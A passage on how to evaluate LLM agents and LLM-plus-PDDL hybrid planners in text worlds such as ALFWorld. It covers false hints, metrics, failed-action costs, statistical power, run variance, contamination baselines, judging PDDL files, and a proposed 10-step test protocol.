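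Some hints about missing facts should be wrong, because a test with only true hints can't show how much false ones hurt performance. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, tested GiGPO-7B, a small language model that other researchers had trained on ALFWorld by trial and error. It completed 91.8% of the unseen games without a hint, 99.3% with a true hint about the object's location and 64.9% with a false one. A true hint therefore raised the success rate by 7.5 points and a false one lowered it by 26.9, so this agent benefits from following hints only if their source is right more than about 78% of the time.

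False stored advice can do similar damage. In *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (2026), replacing 20% of an agent's saved lessons with false ones lowered its goal-completion score from 63.0 to 46.7.

A fair test should run both designs on the same current model and repeat the comparison with at least one other model. In the 2025 Coin Collector games, GPT-4.1 did better acting directly and o3-mini did better writing PDDL, so a test with only one of them would have been misleading. Someone choosing a system may also want to compare the designs when each uses the model that suits it best.

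### What to measure

| Measure | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Success | Whether the agent met every requirement |
| Partial completion | The share of requirements it met |
| Failed actions | Attempts that the world rejected |
| Irreversible actions | Steps that nobody can undo, including wrong ones that worked |
| Model calls and tokens | Delay and expense, including hidden reasoning where providers report it |
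| Questions asked | The burden on the user, and how often an answer changed the result |
| Variation between runs | Whether the agent succeeds every time or only sometimes |

Success rates alone can hide large differences between models. In the test by Goebel and Zips, GPT-o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking solved the same share of problems, but 73% of the actions GPT-o1 planned were executable, compared with 51% for Claude.

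Irreversible actions need to be counted separately from failed actions because they often execute successfully even when they are mistakes. For example, if an agent throws out the wrong box, a count of failed actions would not include it.

Variation between runs matters because people usually want an agent that works every time. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and an agent that has an even chance on every task both average 50%. But in five attempts at each task, the first agent solves half of the tasks all five times, while the second does so for only about 3%. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found a gap of this kind in coding agents. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times.

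### When a failed action costs more

Suppose two systems each solve 90% of the tasks, and the team measures cost in model calls. If a system makes $m$ calls and $f$ failed actions per task, and each failed action costs as much as $c$ calls, the total cost is

$$C = m + cf.$$

| System | Model calls | Failed actions | Cost if $c = 1$ | Cost if $c = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 10 |
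| B | 3 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 43 |

System B does better when a failed action is as minor as clicking a dead link, and system A does far better when a failed action is as serious as dropping a plate. The two are equal when $c = 3/1.8$, or about 1.7. Because users weigh failed actions differently, a paper should report calls and failed actions separately so that readers can apply their own value of $c$. If the systems also differ in how many tasks they solve, the comparison needs a penalty for unfinished tasks too.

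### How many tasks are enough

Suppose system A solves all ten tasks in a test and system B solves five of them. The five tasks that both solved say nothing about which is better. On the other five, only A succeeded. If the systems were equally good, each of these five would be as likely to favor B as A, and the probability that all five would favor the same system is

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625.$$

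If system A solves ten tasks and system B solves seven of them, the two differ on only three tasks. An exact two-sided sign test then gives $p = 2 \times (1/2)^3 = 0.25$, which is above the usual 5% threshold. In its robot test, SCLPlan beat both ReAct and the version with only the check by these scores. Even when every difference favors the same system, at least six differences are needed for $p$ to fall below 5%.

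The choice of statistical test can matter with so few tasks. The mid-p test, a common variant for small samples, counts half the probability of the observed result, which lowers $p$ for ten against five to 0.031. A team should therefore choose its test before it sees the results. The software for small evaluations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo also warns against bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the results, when an evaluation has fewer than 100 items.

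Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of shared tasks a test needs. For tasks that an agent either solves or fails, it is equivalent to

$$N \approx 7.85 \cdot \frac{d - \delta^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the true difference between the success rates and $d$ is the share of tasks that exactly one of the systems solves. For a ten-point difference, this gives:

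| Solved only by A | Solved only by B | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1% | about 90 |
| 15% | 5% | about 150 |
| 20% | 10% | about 230 |
| 25% | 15% | about 310 |

Detecting a ten-point difference between two systems usually takes between 100 and 300 tasks. This range assumes a two-sided test at the 5% level, an 80% chance of detecting the difference, one run per task, one planned comparison and independent tasks. Comparing how far the two systems' scores drop from the complete to the incomplete versions of the tasks takes about twice as many tasks if the gap between the systems varies independently in the two versions.

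The assumption of independent tasks often fails. Muriki and colleagues ran 450 episodes per agent, but these came from only seven chores, or about 64 episodes each. If results within a chore were correlated at just 0.1, the 450 episodes would be about as informative as 60 independent ones. Adding a new chore is therefore more useful than repeating an old one.

A fair test still needs repeated runs. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and scores still varied at temperature 0, which should remove randomness from the model's choices. A test with 100 tasks would vary about twice as much. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that, with failed runs included, differences between agent configurations explained only 39.4% of the variation in scores. By the standard formula,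 averaging three runs would raise that share to about 66%.

### Familiar worlds

Much of the evidence on hybrids comes from ALFWorld, but an agent can do well there without handling missing information well. Chen and Chen wrote a script, with no language model, that searches the furniture in a fixed order based on where each type of object tends to be in the training games. At each stop, it checks only whether the object is there, and once it finds the object, it follows a fixed routine for that type of task. The script completed all 134 unseen games in an average of 9.7 steps, so a hybrid's score of 95% or 100% on these games is weak evidence that the hybrid can cope with an unfamiliar home.

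Some versions of ALFWorld also give the agent a list of permitted actions, which includes taking a bowl from a cabinet only if the bowl is there. When Chen and Chen blanked out every observation but left this list, GiGPO-7B still completed 74.6% of the games. When they also added false "take" actions to the list, it completed 23.9%. The model was never trained on such lists, which may explain part of the drop.

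These results don't prove contamination, meaning that a model saw the test material during training. GiGPO-7B trained openly on ALFWorld's training games, and the script contains no language model. Outsiders usually can't check commercial models for contamination. But ALFWorld has been public since 2020, and Goebel and Zips suspected that models without extended reasoning did so well on an old elevator-planning problem because they had seen it before.

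Changing the wording of a task is an easy way to test whether an agent relies on familiar text. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) reworded ALFWorld's instructions, and ReAct's success rate fell from 80.7% to 63.8% with one model and from 54.0% to 29.0% with another. In the study with the false lessons, replacing 32 object names in the feedback with synonyms lowered ReAct's goal-completion score from 55.3 to 30.0. This drop overstates the reliance on memory, because commands still had to use the old names, so the agent also had to translate. Hybrids need the same tests, because the language model that writes the files may rely on familiar names even though the planner doesn't.

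Text games also report every result correctly, which real sensors don't. When Chen and Chen made 30% of object-handling actions fail silently, their script's success rate fell from 100% to 33.6%. Adding a step that repeated any action answered with "Nothing happens" restored the rate to 100%. GiGPO-7B repeated a silently failed action in only 13 of 403 cases but still completed 87.3% of the games because it usually discovered the failure later. A test should also make the robot occasionally overlook an object, which would hurt systems such as LLM-DP and MemPlan that never search a place twice.

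### Judging the result and the files

Many tasks have several acceptable end states, so the scorer should check whether the result meets a set of conditions, not whether it matches a single reference. If the user doesn't care which cabinet the mug goes in, any cabinet should count. If the user does care but hasn't said, the test designers have to choose the intended cabinet beforehand and let the agent ask. The conditions should also cover things the agent should leave alone, such as the other dishes.

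If a language model does the scoring, people should label a sample of the same results so that researchers can estimate and correct the model's bias. Arawjo found that significance tests on a model's raw scores produce too many false positives, sometimes even when the model agrees closely with human judges.

A hybrid can also succeed with a PDDL file that misdescribes the world, though this seems to be rare in Coin Collector. In Huang and colleagues' runs, agents that assumed missing connections often ended up in a different room from the one in their plan, but this happened in only 4 of 1,141 successful planning rounds. Huang and colleagues also inspected 20 successes by hand and found no faulty PDDL, though a true rate as high as 14% could produce that result by chance.

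Judging a file is harder without running its plan in the world. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, accepted a problem file if it had no formal errors, led to a valid plan and satisfied a language-model critic. On one set of problems, 58% of the files passed, but only 42% matched the reference file. On problems with numbers and durations, 73% passed and 7% matched. Different files can describe the same task, so the share of faulty files is probably smaller than these gaps suggest.

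Language models are poor at judging whether a planner's input files are correct. Rosa and colleagues' language-model critic agreed with a manual check on 13 of 24 files, rejecting eight good ones and accepting three bad ones. In *Text2World* (2025), a language model looking for errors in domain files was right 55% of the time, close to chance.

*SPAR* (2025), which generates domain files for flying robots, uses a better check when the true domain file is available. It runs the plan from the generated file under the true rules, and the true plan under the generated rules. For example, if the generated rule for heating a mug omits the requirement that the door be closed, the generated plan fails under the true rules. If the rule wrongly requires the kitchen light to be on, the true plan fails under the generated rules. In SPAR's results, true plans worked under the generated rules more often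 than generated plans worked under the true rules, which suggests that the generated files omitted necessary conditions more often than they added unnecessary ones. Each plan tests only the rules it uses, so the check needs many different problems.

### A protocol

A team with a text simulator could run the following test:

1. Write 300 tasks across as many homes and types of chore as possible, with new layouts, object names and wording. Define success as a set of conditions on the final state.
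2. Make a complete version of each task and one incomplete version. Divide the incomplete versions equally among missing facts, outdated facts, missing rules, ambiguous requests and absent objects.
3. Build three agents with the same current model: the hybrid, the same hybrid with a language model in place of the planner, and a ReAct agent. Give all three the same rules, examples, error messages, resets, token limit and chance to ask questions.
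4. Write a simple search script as a baseline. If it solves nearly everything, make the tasks harder.
5. Before the main runs, choose the main comparison, the statistical test and a few values for the cost of a failed action.
6. Run every agent three times on both versions of every task, which takes 5,400 episodes. For the 60 tasks with a missing fact, add versions with a true hint and a false hint, for another 1,080.
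7. Repeat a sample of the tasks with silent failures and overlooked objects.
8. Average the three runs of each task before comparing agents. Report the level, the drop and every measure in the table above, with results for each kind of gap.
9. Check a random sample of the hybrid's successes for PDDL that misdescribes the world.
10. Repeat the test with a second current model, and publish the tasks, prompts and full records.

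With 60 tasks for each kind of information gap, only large differences within one kind will be clear. A team that can run only 150 tasks can still compare levels of performance, but it will probably miss a ten-point difference in how much performance drops.
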